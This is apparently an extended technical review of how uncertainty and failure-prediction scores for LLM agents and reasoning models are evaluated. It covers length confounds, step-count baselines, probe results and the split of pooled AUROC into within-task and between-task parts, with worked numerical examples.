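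A simple example shows the size of the distortion. Suppose there are 100 short and 100 long answers, half of each correct, and a score that is high for every short answer and low for every long one. The score's true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks 30 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.66.

Santilli and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary grading noise. If the grader's mistakes are independent of the uncertainty score, they pull the measured AUROC toward 0.5 but don't systematically favor any method. If the mistakes correlate with the score, they can bias the AUROC up or down, and more data won't remove that bias.

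Their experiment crossed eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, four datasets and four models. Simple counts of tokens or characters were competitive with real uncertainty methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when language models did the grading. People labeled 450 of the answers, and the language-model graders agreed best with those labels. This suggests that much of the length counts' success under the other graders came from the grading.

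Many agent benchmarks avoid this error by checking the final state of a program or a simulated room. A step budget can still favor scores that rise with step count, but it doesn't mislabel any runs.

### Can dividing by length, or a regression, remove the trend?

The usual remedy for single answers is to divide the uncertainty score by the number of tokens. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* that this often reverses the bias. They fitted straight lines to uncertainty against output length, with both normalized. The slopes below are for Llama 3.1 8B, and a positive slope means longer outputs look more uncertain.

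| Task | Whole output (negative log-probability) | Same, averaged per token | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (WMT14) | +0.45 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | +0.42 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| News summaries (XSum) | +0.14 | −0.26 | −0.28 |

On the news summaries, dividing by length reversed the length trend and made it stronger, possibly because some of an output's uncertainty, such as how to begin, doesn't depend on length. If total uncertainty is 2 + 0.1L for an output of L tokens, the average is 0.30 per token at 10 tokens and 0.12 at 100, even though each additional token adds the same 0.1. An agent that chooses a plan at the start and then carries out routine steps could show the same pattern.

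UNCERTAINTY-LINE estimates the trend from data instead of assuming that it is proportional to length:

1. Generate outputs for a training set, and record each output's length L and uncertainty u.
2. Fit a straight line, û = αL + β, by least squares.
3. For each new output, subtract the prediction and use the residual, u − û, as the corrected score.
4. If quality really does change with length, fit a second line to labeled outputs, q̂ = δL + γ, and use u − û − q̂ instead.

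For example, suppose the first line is û = 0.02L + 1. A 20-token output with an uncertainty of 1.9 and a 100-token output with 3.5 are both 0.5 above the line, so they get the same corrected score. Now suppose expected quality falls with length as q̂ = 0.9 − 0.003L. The fourth step turns the scores into −0.34 and −0.10, so the longer output counts as riskier. How much of the length effect returns depends on the relative scales of u and q, since the formula adds them without a weight.

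Vashurin and colleagues measured how much average quality improves when a user rejects the most uncertain outputs first. Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, is 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect ranking by quality. On translation, the correction raised the ratio for whole-output probability by 0.09 to 0.18 on average, depending on the quality metric. It raised the ratio for the per-token average by 0.02 to 0.05. A score based on the similarity of repeated outputs had little length trend on these tasks, and its ratio hardly changed.

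The math results are harder to interpret. Longer solutions were more often wrong but had lower per-token uncertainty, so the raw score tended to rate them as more reliable than shorter ones. Correcting the score for length raised the ratio by 0.09. But the fourth step deliberately puts length back in as a predictor, and the experiments did not test length alone for comparison, so some of the gain may come from knowing that long solutions tend to be wrong. The whole-output probability score already rose with length, and correcting it brought no gain on this task.

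More flexible curves did not clearly improve on the straight line. On translation with Llama, quadratic fits were often worse than linear ones, and cubic fits were about as good. The team warns that a straight line may not be enough for dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall in phases. The fourth step also requires labeled examples.

### Why agents are a harder case

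The correction works well for translation because the source sentence largely determines the output's length. Removing the length trend therefore discards little information about translation errors. An agent's errors, however, add steps, so the same correction can remove information about those errors.

Suppose successful attempts at a task take 20 steps and have an uncertainty score of 0.3, while failed attempts take 40 steps and score 0.5 because the agent has noticed that something is wrong. The score separates the two groups perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. A line fitted to score against length passes through both groups, so every residual is zero and AUROC drops to 0.5. The fourth step of UNCERTAINTY-LINE would bring AUROC back to 1, but only by using length as the predictor, and the agent's own doubts would contribute nothing.

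Dividing by length is also risky for agents. Tayebati and colleagues point out that a model's token-level confidence can stay high while the agent repeats itself in a loop. As the loop continues, predictable text makes up more of the run, so average uncertainty may fall while failure becomes more likely.

A correction applied during the run would have to use the step index instead of the final length, so it would subtract the same amount from the score of every run at step 12. This can change how a run at step 12 ranks against one at step 30, but not how two runs at step 12 rank against each other. Comparing runs at the same step therefore controls for step index without a regression or the assumption that the trend is linear.

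## Do uncertainty scores beat step count and other simple predictors?

The answer depends on the task and on how agents fail at it. On short question-answering runs, an agent's stated confidence can rank outcomes better than the number of steps taken so far. On long ALFWorld runs, the number of steps alone ranks outcomes much better than stated confidence does. For most trained predictors the answer is unknown, because researchers have compared them with other uncertainty scores but not with length.

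### What each simple predictor uses

A simple predictor, or baseline, turns one or two easily observed facts about a run into a forecast.

| Predictor | Information used | Available | Can it rank two attempts at the same task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task category | The kind of task, such as cleaning an object | Before the run | No |
| Question-only difficulty | The task description | Before the run | No |
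| Step index | Steps taken so far | During the run | Only at different steps |
| Share of budget used | Step index divided by step budget | During the run | Only at different steps |
| Tokens spent | Tokens used so far | During the run | Yes |
| Final length | Total number of steps | After the run | Yes |

If every run has the same budget, the share of budget used carries the same information as the step index. It adds information only when budgets differ, because a run at step 10 of 12 is in a worse position than one at step 10 of 50.

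A live baseline can use anything in the table except final length, which is unknown until the run ends. Lin and colleagues' live baseline, which they call causal, uses step index and budget. Hathidara's depth-only baseline uses the same idea. An after-the-fact baseline, which Lin and colleagues call post-hoc, also uses final length.

The difference between the two can be large. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, an agent answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, with a limit of six steps. Of the 201 runs that ended after exactly three steps, 77.1% succeeded, compared with 13.3% of the 15 that reached the limit. Adding final length to the baseline raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645 and lowered its Brier score from 0.228 to 0.204, but a live monitor can't get this improvement because final length isn't available until the run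 ends.

On ALFWorld, a run's final length predicts almost perfectly whether it succeeded. Adding final length raised the live baseline's AUROC from 0.768 to about 0.985 for the Llama agent, and cut the Brier score from 0.168 to about 0.003 for the Qwen agent. Failed ALFWorld runs tend to continue until the budget runs out, so a run that stopped at step 18 almost certainly completed the task.

Final length is a legitimate predictor once the run is over, because someone deciding whether to accept a coding agent's patch can look up how many steps it took. Any score computed from a finished run should therefore have to beat final length. That includes confidence at the last step, for which *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.85. The comparison should leave out runs that ended without an answer, since those failures are obvious without an uncertainty score. Twelve of the 300 HotpotQA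 runs ended this way.

### How Lin and colleagues compared confidence with step index

The HotpotQA agent, built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could only search for a page by title or submit an answer. At each step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be correct. Lin and colleagues treated every step as a checkpoint, which gave 954 forecasts from 300 runs. The agent succeeded in 65.7% of runs.

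The live baseline was a logistic regression on the step index. Unlike the agent's stated confidence, it had to learn from runs with known outcomes, so the team took several precautions:

1. They split the runs into two halves, fitted the baseline on each half and scored it on the other. All steps of a run stayed in the same half, so the baseline never learned from a run it was scored on.
2. They drew 2,000 bootstrap samples, each made by picking 300 runs at random with replacement. They resampled whole runs because all steps of a run share one outcome.
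3. In each sample they refitted the baseline and subtracted its result from the agent's. The spread of these paired differences gives a confidence interval.
4. They corrected for the number of comparisons with Holm's method. With twelve comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11 and so on, and everything after the first miss also counts as a miss.

The correction matters because twelve independent comparisons at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive when no real differences exist. Refitting roughly doubled the width of the intervals for the fitted predictors and changed two results. The baseline no longer appeared better calibrated than the agent's confidence. The agent's confidence also showed a small advantage in ranking, where there had appeared to be no difference without refitting.

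These are the AUROCs for the three configurations with open models:

| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Prefix product of action confidences | Step index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence ranked slightly better than step index. The average paired difference was 0.045, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.112. This is larger than the 0.029 in the table because each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct runs, so the baseline has less data to learn from. The difference was not significant after Holm's correction, so the two predictors are best regarded as close. The prefix product's advantage of 0.085 remained significant.

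Stated confidence did worse as a probability than the step-index baseline, with a Brier score of 0.251 against 0.228, but the comparison is a little unfair because only the baseline had learned from outcomes. After recalibration on the same data, stated confidence scored 0.229, about the same as the baseline. With 25 labeled runs, both the baseline and the recalibrated confidence were better calibrated than the raw confidence in about three quarters of trials. More labels did not help the baseline rank runs, and its AUROC stayed near 0.56.

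Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, succeeded on 71.7% of the same 300 questions and averaged only 2.7 steps. The AUROC of the step index fell to 0.495, no better than chance. Stated confidence and the prefix product both had higher AUROCs, and the differences remained significant after correction. Both were still clearly worse than the baseline as probabilities, with Brier scores about 0.05 higher.

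The result reversed on ALFWorld, where step index did better than stated confidence on AUROC, Brier score and calibration error for both agents. All of these differences remained significant after correction. Each agent played the same 134 games about three or four times, so the team resampled whole games to compute the confidence intervals for these differences.

The prefix product shrinks with every step even when the agent's confidence in its actions stays the same, so its large advantage over stated confidence on ALFWorld may come from step count. Its AUROC was statistically indistinguishable from the step index's for the Qwen agent and about 0.10 lower for the Llama agent. The product's AUROC of 0.732 is therefore weak evidence that the agent's confidence in its actions carries any information. The evidence is stronger on HotpotQA, where the product beat the step index.

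Lin and colleagues did not test a frontier model on long runs. Gemini answered only the short HotpotQA questions, and both ALFWorld agents use small open models. They also discarded 3 of the 16 Llama batches because the program that labeled individual steps took too long, and the discarded runs may have differed from the rest.

### Why the better predictor changes

The step index can rank outcomes only if successful and failed runs differ in length. Suppose one successful run takes a steps and one failed run takes b steps, where b is at least a. Every step is a checkpoint, and the predictor's confidence falls by a fixed amount at each step. Pick a random checkpoint from each run. The chance that the successful one has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half, is

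$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{a}{2b}$$

If both runs take 3 steps, this is 0.5. If the success takes 10 steps and the failure 50, it is 0.90. The predictor still assigns both runs the same confidence at any given step, so the increase to 0.90 comes entirely from the failed run's late checkpoints, which have no counterpart in the successful run.

This explains most of the reversal. Two thirds of the Qwen agent's HotpotQA runs had exactly three steps, and Gemini's runs were shorter still, so the step index carried little information about whether a run would succeed. The Qwen agent on ALFWorld averaged 33.5 steps and succeeded in 51% of runs. If every failed run used all 50 steps, the successful ones must have averaged about 18, and the formula gives 0.82. The measured 0.755 is lower, probably because successful runs varied in length and the longer ones contributed more checkpoints.

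Task difficulty also makes the step index a better predictor on ALFWorld. The Qwen agent's easiest type of task took 16.3 steps on average and succeeded 96.7% of the time, while the hardest took 46.1 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. Most of the easy tasks are over by step 40, so a checkpoint that late probably comes from a hard one.

Lin and colleagues did not include task type as a baseline, and it would probably have done well. In a test with equal numbers of the easiest and hardest chores, a predictor using only task type would have an AUROC of 0.92 when scored by run.

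How well step count predicts failure depends on how the agent stops as well as on the task. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tests agents on 200 multiple-choice questions that they answer with the help of a chemistry simulator, in at most 24 steps. The strongest agents, built on Claude Opus and Sonnet, reached the step limit in more than 60% of their failed runs. Agents built on mid-level GPT models failed by answering too soon. Their failed runs had a median of 7 to 9 steps, and fewer than 10% reached the limit. A long run is therefore a much stronger sign of failure for the Claude agents than for the GPT agents, even on the same questions, so a step-count baseline fitted to one agent may not work for another.

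The Llama agent's AUROC of 0.293 may also reflect position in the run more than a tendency to be more confident in failing runs. Its stated chance of success rose as runs went on, while successful runs finished and dropped out of the sample, so high confidence became associated with late steps and therefore with failure. Inverting the score would give an AUROC of 0.707, still below the step index's 0.768. The agent's confidence might be uninformative or even mildly useful at any given step and still score far below chance when steps are mixed.

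### Holistic Trajectory Calibration uses length as an input

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the 48-feature predictor from Zhang and colleagues, scores finished runs, so final length is a fair baseline for it. Five of its features describe the size of the run: step count, token counts for the first and last steps, and the mean and standard deviation of tokens per step. Step count was among the three most heavily weighted features in 8 of 40 fits. Zhang and colleagues compared the method with verbalized confidence, average token probabilities and several neural networks, but not with a length-only predictor.

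An experiment that removed groups of features comes close to one. On 3,446 runs from seven benchmarks, the predictor had these AUROCs:

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The five size features | 0.783 |
| The 43 other features | 0.842 |
| All 48 | 0.843 |

The size features do surprisingly well given that none of them are token probabilities. Adding the other 43 features raises AUROC by 0.060. Adding the size features to those 43 raises it by only 0.001, far less than the variation between repeated fits. Taken at face value, these results mean that the other features already capture the predictive information in length and add more.

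One reason for caution is that the test mixes seven benchmarks with very different success rates. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the 48-feature version on one benchmark at a time, its AUROC ranged from 0.617 to 0.788, compared with 0.843 on the pooled data. A larger training set may account for some of that gap. But a predictor can also score higher on the pooled data by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, and both token counts and token probabilities could help it do so.

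The second is that some of the other 43 features also measure length. One important group is based on a quantity that the paper calls entropy. It isn't the usual entropy over candidates for the next token. For a step of n tokens, the method takes the model's confidence r in each token, divides by the total so that the values sum to 1, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \log \pi_i, \qquad \pi_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}$$

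If the model is equally confident in every token, H equals log n, however high or low that confidence is. H is then 4.6 for a 100-token step and 5.3 for a 200-token step. Halving the model's confidence in half of the tokens would lower H by only 0.06, while doubling the number of tokens raises it by 0.69. So this feature mostly measures step length. Its average over the run was among the five most heavily weighted features in 15 of the 40 fits, more often than any other feature.

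Removing the five size features therefore still leaves much information about length in the predictor. The 0.842 result shows that the size features are redundant, but not that the method would work without information about length. A cleaner experiment would also remove the entropy features, or compare the full method with a flexible predictor given only step and token counts.

### Probes and abstraction scores

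Mammen and colleagues did not include an explicit step count among their predictors or test a length-only baseline. They compared the activation probe described earlier and Latent Trajectory Dynamics, which uses 28 features to summarize how a model's activations change over the run, with average token probability and Holistic Trajectory Calibration. The probe had a higher AUROC than Holistic Trajectory Calibration in eight of nine model-task pairs, for example 0.842 against 0.743 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model writing database queries.

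Holistic Trajectory Calibration includes step count, so this is indirect evidence that activations contain information beyond step count. It isn't conclusive, because a predictor with 48 features can do worse than its best single feature when it has little training data. On Bash, which had only 200 tasks, Holistic Trajectory Calibration's AUROC was 0.575 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and step count alone might have done better.

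Length can also affect these methods indirectly. One feature of Latent Trajectory Dynamics is path efficiency, the straight-line distance between the first and last activations divided by the total distance traveled. If activations moved at random, this ratio would be roughly one over the square root of the number of moves, or 0.50 for a 5-step run (four moves) and 0.33 for a 10-step run (nine moves). The probe averages activations over steps, which removes the direct effect of the step count, but the activations may still reflect how much text the model has processed.

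As a precaution, Mammen and colleagues left out the final command that submits an answer, so the probe couldn't learn to detect submission itself. But each model attempted each task once, with a limit of ten turns, so the results can't show whether the probe detects mistakes or hard tasks.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, by Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin, includes length as a baseline. Their method cuts an agent's reasoning into pieces and asks a language model which of two pieces is more abstract. It uses many such comparisons to place every piece on a scale from broad plans to small details. A trained classifier then predicts failure from the shape of the resulting curve, such as how the reasoning moves between planning and detail. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals.

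On runs by SWE-agent, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.89. It was compared with length in a different experiment, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 made five attempts at each of a set of science olympiad problems. Rejecting the attempts that the classifier rated poorly raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%, which is 39.5% of the improvement possible with perfect recognition of correct attempts. At every rejection rate, rejecting attempts by classifier score gave higher accuracy than rejecting them by length alone.

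This is one of the few direct comparisons in which a trained predictor beats length. It doesn't show how close length alone could have come to the 0.89 on SWE-agent runs. The method also failed on graduate-level multiple-choice questions and on reasoning by Qwen3-30B, and *The Geometry of Reasoning Failure* (Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin) describes the signal as depending on both the model and the problem.

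### Length as a confidence score in its own right

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), Devic, Peale and colleagues recommend using length itself as the uncertainty score. They studied reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward a single answer, which is a simpler setting than an agent's run. They found that trace length ranks answers about as well as verbalized confidence, and that the two are complementary. The effect remained after they adjusted for problem difficulty and for one popular training method's tendency to make traces longer.

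Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, repeated part of this work with eight open models on five benchmarks, sampling eight answers to every question. Length had an AUROC of 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions and 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended math. Devic and colleagues had found values of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and only 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and concluded that length becomes informative because of reasoning training. Althoubi found no such difference on a standard set of math problems. The AUROC of length averaged 0.872 for models that reasoned before answering and 0.878 for those that didn't, and a Gemma model with no reasoning training had the highest value.

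The likely explanation is the same as for HotpotQA and ALFWorld. Answers to multiple-choice questions vary little in length, but solutions to open-ended math problems vary a lot. Harder problems need longer solutions, so solution length is a good sign of difficulty. Errors by an automatic grader are unlikely to explain the math results, since Althoubi graded answers by exact match.

However, length transfers poorly between settings. When Althoubi moved from the math problems to the four other benchmarks, the AUROC of length fell by 0.079 to 0.220 across all eight models. For six of them, no other signal's AUROC fell more. *SELFDOUBT* likewise describes both trace length and verbalized confidence as inconsistent across models. It instead uses the ratio of how often a model hedges to how often it checks its work, which should depend less on length because both counts tend to grow with the text.

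*U-Space* (2026) found that wrong answers had longer traces on all four of its benchmarks, with medians 1.33 to 4.79 times those of correct answers. However, the two distributions overlapped so much that length was little help in judging any single answer. The study also tested the effect of length directly by keeping the question and answer fixed and lengthening the reasoning between them without adding useful information. Some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combined values along the trace. Because the question and answer hadn't changed, these shifts were responses to length itself, not to difficulty or answer quality.

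### Testing what a score adds

Comparing two AUROCs shows which predictor is better on its own. It doesn't show whether a score contains information that the baseline lacks. Suppose 75% of successful runs and 25% of failed runs are short. A predictor that uses only this fact has an AUROC of 0.75. Now consider two confidence scores:

- Score A is high for exactly the short runs. Its AUROC is 0.75.
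- Score B is high for 60% of successes and 40% of failures, whatever their length. Its AUROC is 0.60.

Adding B to trajectory length raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.79, while adding A leaves it at 0.75, even though A looks much better than B when each is judged alone. B is therefore the more useful score when step count is already available.

A test of added value therefore fits two predictors to the same runs, one using the baseline alone and one using the baseline plus the score, and compares them on held-out runs. This tests the earlier condition c ⊥ Y | L, under which the score c adds no information about Y once the length L is known.

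An uncertainty score can have a high AUROC and still not beat step count or another simple predictor. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each run to a sequence of action types, such as search, edit and execute. It counts how often each type follows each other type across many runs, then measures how unusual a given run's sequence is. Features built this way predicted failure with an AUROC of up to 0.94. If the failed runs were also longer, step count alone might account for part of that performance.

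A score that predicts failure better than trajectory length could still be tracking task difficulty, because a hard bug may lead to an unusual sequence of actions in every attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore measures how much of a predictor's AUROC remains when the model and the task are both fixed.

Another approach is to subtract the part of a score that length predicts and test the remainder. Althoubi did this with a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait". For one Qwen model on math problems, the subtraction lowered the count's AUROC from 0.807 to 0.474, which is about chance, because longer solutions contain more hedging words. Althoubi recommends reporting a length-only baseline beside every new score.

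Subtraction is harder to interpret for agents because their errors cause some of the extra length. Comparing the baseline alone with the baseline plus the score avoids part of this problem because it leaves the score unchanged, but information shared by the score and the baseline still counts toward the baseline. For example, if an agent has doubts because it is stuck in a loop, and the loop also makes the run long, the test attributes that information to length. This is reasonable for someone choosing a monitor, who can easily count steps, but a score that adds nothing to the baseline doesn't show that the agent was unaware of the problem.

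Lin and colleagues' paired differences show which single predictor to use. On ALFWorld, replacing a step counter with the agent's stated confidence would clearly be a mistake. They did not test whether adding stated confidence to the step counter would help. Even the Qwen agent's weak 0.533 leaves room for an improvement, because the step index can't rank two runs at the same step.

The result of such a test also depends on the baseline. A logistic regression on step count assumes that the chance of success only rises or only falls with length. Among Bai and colleagues' repeated coding attempts, however, accuracy often peaked at an intermediate cost. The regression would miss such a peak, so a score that captured it would appear to add information even if it measured only length. The baseline should therefore allow the chance of success to rise and then fall with length, and it should use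 final length only if the score does too.

A higher AUROC may also make no practical difference. Althoubi weighted votes among eight sampled answers by confidence scores, including length. Across 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model, none significantly beat a plain majority vote. Length had an AUROC as high as 0.965 in these data, but the weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain one 98.5% of the time.

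## How can a pooled metric look good when the score knows only which tasks are hard?

On a benchmark with many tasks, almost every success–failure pair comes from two different tasks. Pooled AUROC therefore depends mostly on how a score compares runs of different tasks, and hardly at all on how it ranks attempts at the same task.

### Twenty tasks and 10,000 pairs

The score in the earlier example gives every easy run 0.9 and every hard run 0.1. If the agent attempts ten easy tasks and ten hard tasks ten times each, and succeeds nine times on each easy task and once on each hard one, it has 100 successes and 100 failures.

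| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Pairs from the same task | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 8,100 | 0 | Right |
| Easy task | Easy task | 900 | 90 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 900 | 90 | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 100 | 0 | Wrong |

As before, the pooled AUROC is 0.90 (9,000/10,000) and the calibration error is zero. But all ten attempts at a task have the same score, so the within-task AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC on the hard tasks alone is also 0.5, because every pair is tied. The score therefore wouldn't help someone who uses the agent only for hard tasks tell successes from failures.

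Now suppose an oracle knows which attempts will fail, but uses this only to order attempts at the same task. It could give each task its own narrow band of scores and put the successes at the top of the band. Correctly ordering the 180 same-task ties adds 90 points to the count, which raises the pooled AUROC from 0.900 to 0.909. Most readers would regard the two results as practically equal, even though only the second score identifies which attempts at a task will fail.

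Information about the current run can raise pooled AUROC further if the score also uses it across tasks. Adding a small bonus to the score of every run that will succeed would break all 1,800 ties correctly and give a pooled AUROC of 0.99. Pooled AUROC therefore does respond to information about the current run, but a high value alone doesn't show whether the score contains any.

The share of same-task pairs falls as a benchmark adds tasks. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-question version of the example, in which 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same question. Perfect ordering within each question would raise that pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.99. If every task has the same number of attempts, the share can't exceed one divided by the number of tasks, which is 0.2% for a benchmark of 500. Running more attempts per task doesn't raise this limit.

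### Splitting the pooled AUROC

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relationship as an identity. Sort the success–failure pairs into those from the same task and those from different tasks, and let λ be the share from the same task. AUROC is the average credit per pair, so it is also the weighted average of the two groups:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

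In the twenty-task example, λ is 0.018, the within-task part is 0.5, and the between-task part is 8,910/9,820, or 0.907. The within-task pairs therefore contribute 0.009 to the total of 0.900, and the between-task pairs contribute the other 0.891.

A question-only predictor always has a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score. Measuring AUROC within tasks therefore removes everything such a predictor can contribute.

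If each task has only one attempt, no two runs share a task, so λ is zero. The pooled AUROC then compares only runs from different tasks, as in Mammen and colleagues' coding experiments. No analysis of such data can show whether a score would rank two attempts at the same task correctly. Researchers can still test whether the score adds anything to a question-only predictor, but the result depends on how well that predictor measures difficulty. A score that measures difficulty better than the predictor will appear to contain information about the run, even if it contains none.

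Researchers usually have to estimate difficulty from outcomes. A common estimate is the leave-one-out pass rate, which scores each attempt by the success rate of the other attempts at its task. On one of the easy tasks above, each successful attempt scores 8/9, because eight of the other nine succeeded, but the failed attempt scores 9/9. On a hard task, the successful attempt scores 0 and each failed one scores 1/9. Failures outrank successes on every task with both outcomes, so the within-task AUROC is exactly 0.

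That zero is an arithmetic artifact, and 0.5 is still the reference point for a score with no information about the run. The artifact can also lower the pooled AUROC. In the example, it turns all 1,800 ties into errors, so the pooled AUROC drops from 0.90 to 0.81. This drop is usually much smaller when each task has hundreds of attempts and tasks vary widely in difficulty. Estimating the pass rate from a separate batch of attempts avoids the problem, because all the graded attempts at a task then get the same score.

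### How far difficulty alone can go

Researchers have reported AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95 for probes that use a language model's activations to predict whether its reasoning will reach the right answer. Some read only the first few tokens. Bulut used collections of solutions published by other teams to test how much of this performance could be due to difficulty.

The largest collection has 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 math problems. On this collection, the leave-one-out pass rate had an AUROC of 0.873, well inside the range for probes. For 92% of the problems, this predictor used only whether one other attempt had succeeded. It used neither the text of the problem nor anything from the solution it was scoring. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same predictor reached 0.917.

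These results show only that difficulty could account for the published AUROCs. To test whether it does, Bulut rebuilt the closest published experiment on data with many attempts per problem. The data contained 256 attempts at each of 128 math problems by a smaller reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Bulut fed the stored attempts back through a compressed copy of the model to recover its activations, then trained a probe on those activations.

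After four tokens, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 on eight solutions per problem, close to the published 0.84. Bulut then evaluated the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, using 5,632 solutions in total. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It was indistinguishable from chance at all ten points tested, up to token 512. The leave-one-out pass rate had an AUROC of 0.981 on the pooled set, so the probe wasn't an especially good measure even of difficulty.

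The pooled AUROC also fell quickly, to 0.586 by token 16. A probe that detected how the attempt was going should instead improve as the attempt proceeds. Bulut's explanation is that activations still reflect the problem statement at the first few tokens, but reflect it less as the model writes.

One objection is that a probe trained on pooled data will learn difficulty, the easiest predictor of the outcome, and may ignore a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut checked this afterwards by subtracting each problem's average activation before training a new probe. It was still at chance after four tokens, and its best result was 0.556, at token 32.

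Separate probes for each of the 22 problems showed a strong signal in three, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of those three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. So the start of a run can predict failure, but these three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

Bulut also ran a test on new data with one long run per problem and model, where λ is zero. The question-only baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple counts from its text and the identity of the model. Adding fifteen measures from the first 512 tokens, such as entropy and changes in the activations, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 33 runs, the interval for the difference was −0.054 to 0.167, so the test can't rule out a useful gain. For one of the two models,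 the baseline already ranked every run correctly.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* held difficulty constant and found that the confidence models state in words had an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models, and 0.78 on the agent benchmarks. Bulut's 0.496 may be lower largely because the probe reads the opening of a solution, when the mistake that ruins it may not have happened yet.

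### When the remaining budget looks like a breakthrough

A token budget can also make a run's outcome look settled. To find "breakthroughs" in a model's reasoning, researchers cut a run at several points and generate new continuations from each. Most continuations from some point may succeed because the model had just found the key idea, or only because the remaining work now fits within each continuation's fixed budget. A model that needs 3,000 tokens for a problem can't finish it from the start with 1,000, but it can from token 2,200, even if nothing special happened there.

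Bulut's control is a fresh attempt with the same total number of tokens. If B is the budget for a continuation from token t, the advantage of the existing work is

$$\text{adv}(t) = \hat{p}(t; B) - \hat{R}(t + B)$$

where p̂ is the success rate of continuations and R̂ is the success rate of fresh attempts that have t + B tokens. Suppose three quarters of continuations from token 2,200 succeed with 1,000 more tokens. If three quarters of fresh attempts with 3,200 tokens also succeed, the advantage is zero and the apparent breakthrough came from the budget.

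Bulut tested two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 math problems of intermediate difficulty, for 178 problem-model pairs. He cut each run at points from token 16 to token 8,192 and sampled four continuations from each point, with 1,024 tokens for reasoning and 512 for the answer. A breakthrough required a success rate of at least 75%, sustained at the next cut, and an advantage of at least 0.5 over fresh attempts. Only three pairs qualified, and fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens also solved two of those, leaving one.

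In all nine cases where the token totals could be matched exactly, continuing a long Ministral run beat starting again, by a median of 0.31. But fresh attempts with the largest budget reached the 75% threshold in 11 of 13 cases, so the earlier reasoning mostly saved tokens and seldom led to a solution that a fresh attempt couldn't find.

These experiments also show that a problem's difficulty depends on the token budget. Excluding problems that a model could solve almost immediately, Ministral solved none from scratch with 1,024 tokens but 79% with 8,192. Gemma solved 10% to 12% at every budget. A pass rate measured with a small budget would therefore be a poor control for difficulty in Ministral runs with a large one, though it might be adequate for Gemma.

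Some partial runs had no settled outcome. Bulut ran four more continuations from each of 148 cut points where one to three of the first four had succeeded. At 55 of these points, three to five of the eight continuations succeeded. If a partial run has an even chance of success, no score computed at that point can predict which continuation will succeed. A within-task AUROC near 0.5 early in a run may therefore reflect an undecided outcome rather than a weakness in the score.

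The models were small and all the problems were mathematical, so the one-in-178 count may not hold for larger models or for agents. The same control should work in any setting where a run can restart from a saved point.

### Within-task figures depend on their weights

Studies that all measure discrimination within tasks can still get different numbers from the same data, because they average over tasks differently. For example, if a score has an AUROC of 0.5 on a task with five successes and five failures, and 1.0 on a task with nine successes and one failure, its average depends on how the two tasks are weighted.

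| Each task counts in proportion to | Calculation | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Its success–failure pairs (25 and 9) | (25 × 0.5 + 9 × 1) / 34 | 0.63 |
| Its failures (5 and 1) | (5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 6 | 0.58 |
| Nothing; tasks count equally | (0.5 + 1) / 2 | 0.75 |

Only the pair-weighted average fits the identity for pooled AUROC. Zhou and colleagues weight questions equally. For the main figure, Bulut weights each problem by its number of failures, which gives the three problems with a strong early signal only 4% of the weight, compared with 14% if problems counted equally. The choice hardly mattered here, since weighting by pairs gave 0.515 instead of 0.496, but it could matter a lot for a score that works only where failures are rare.

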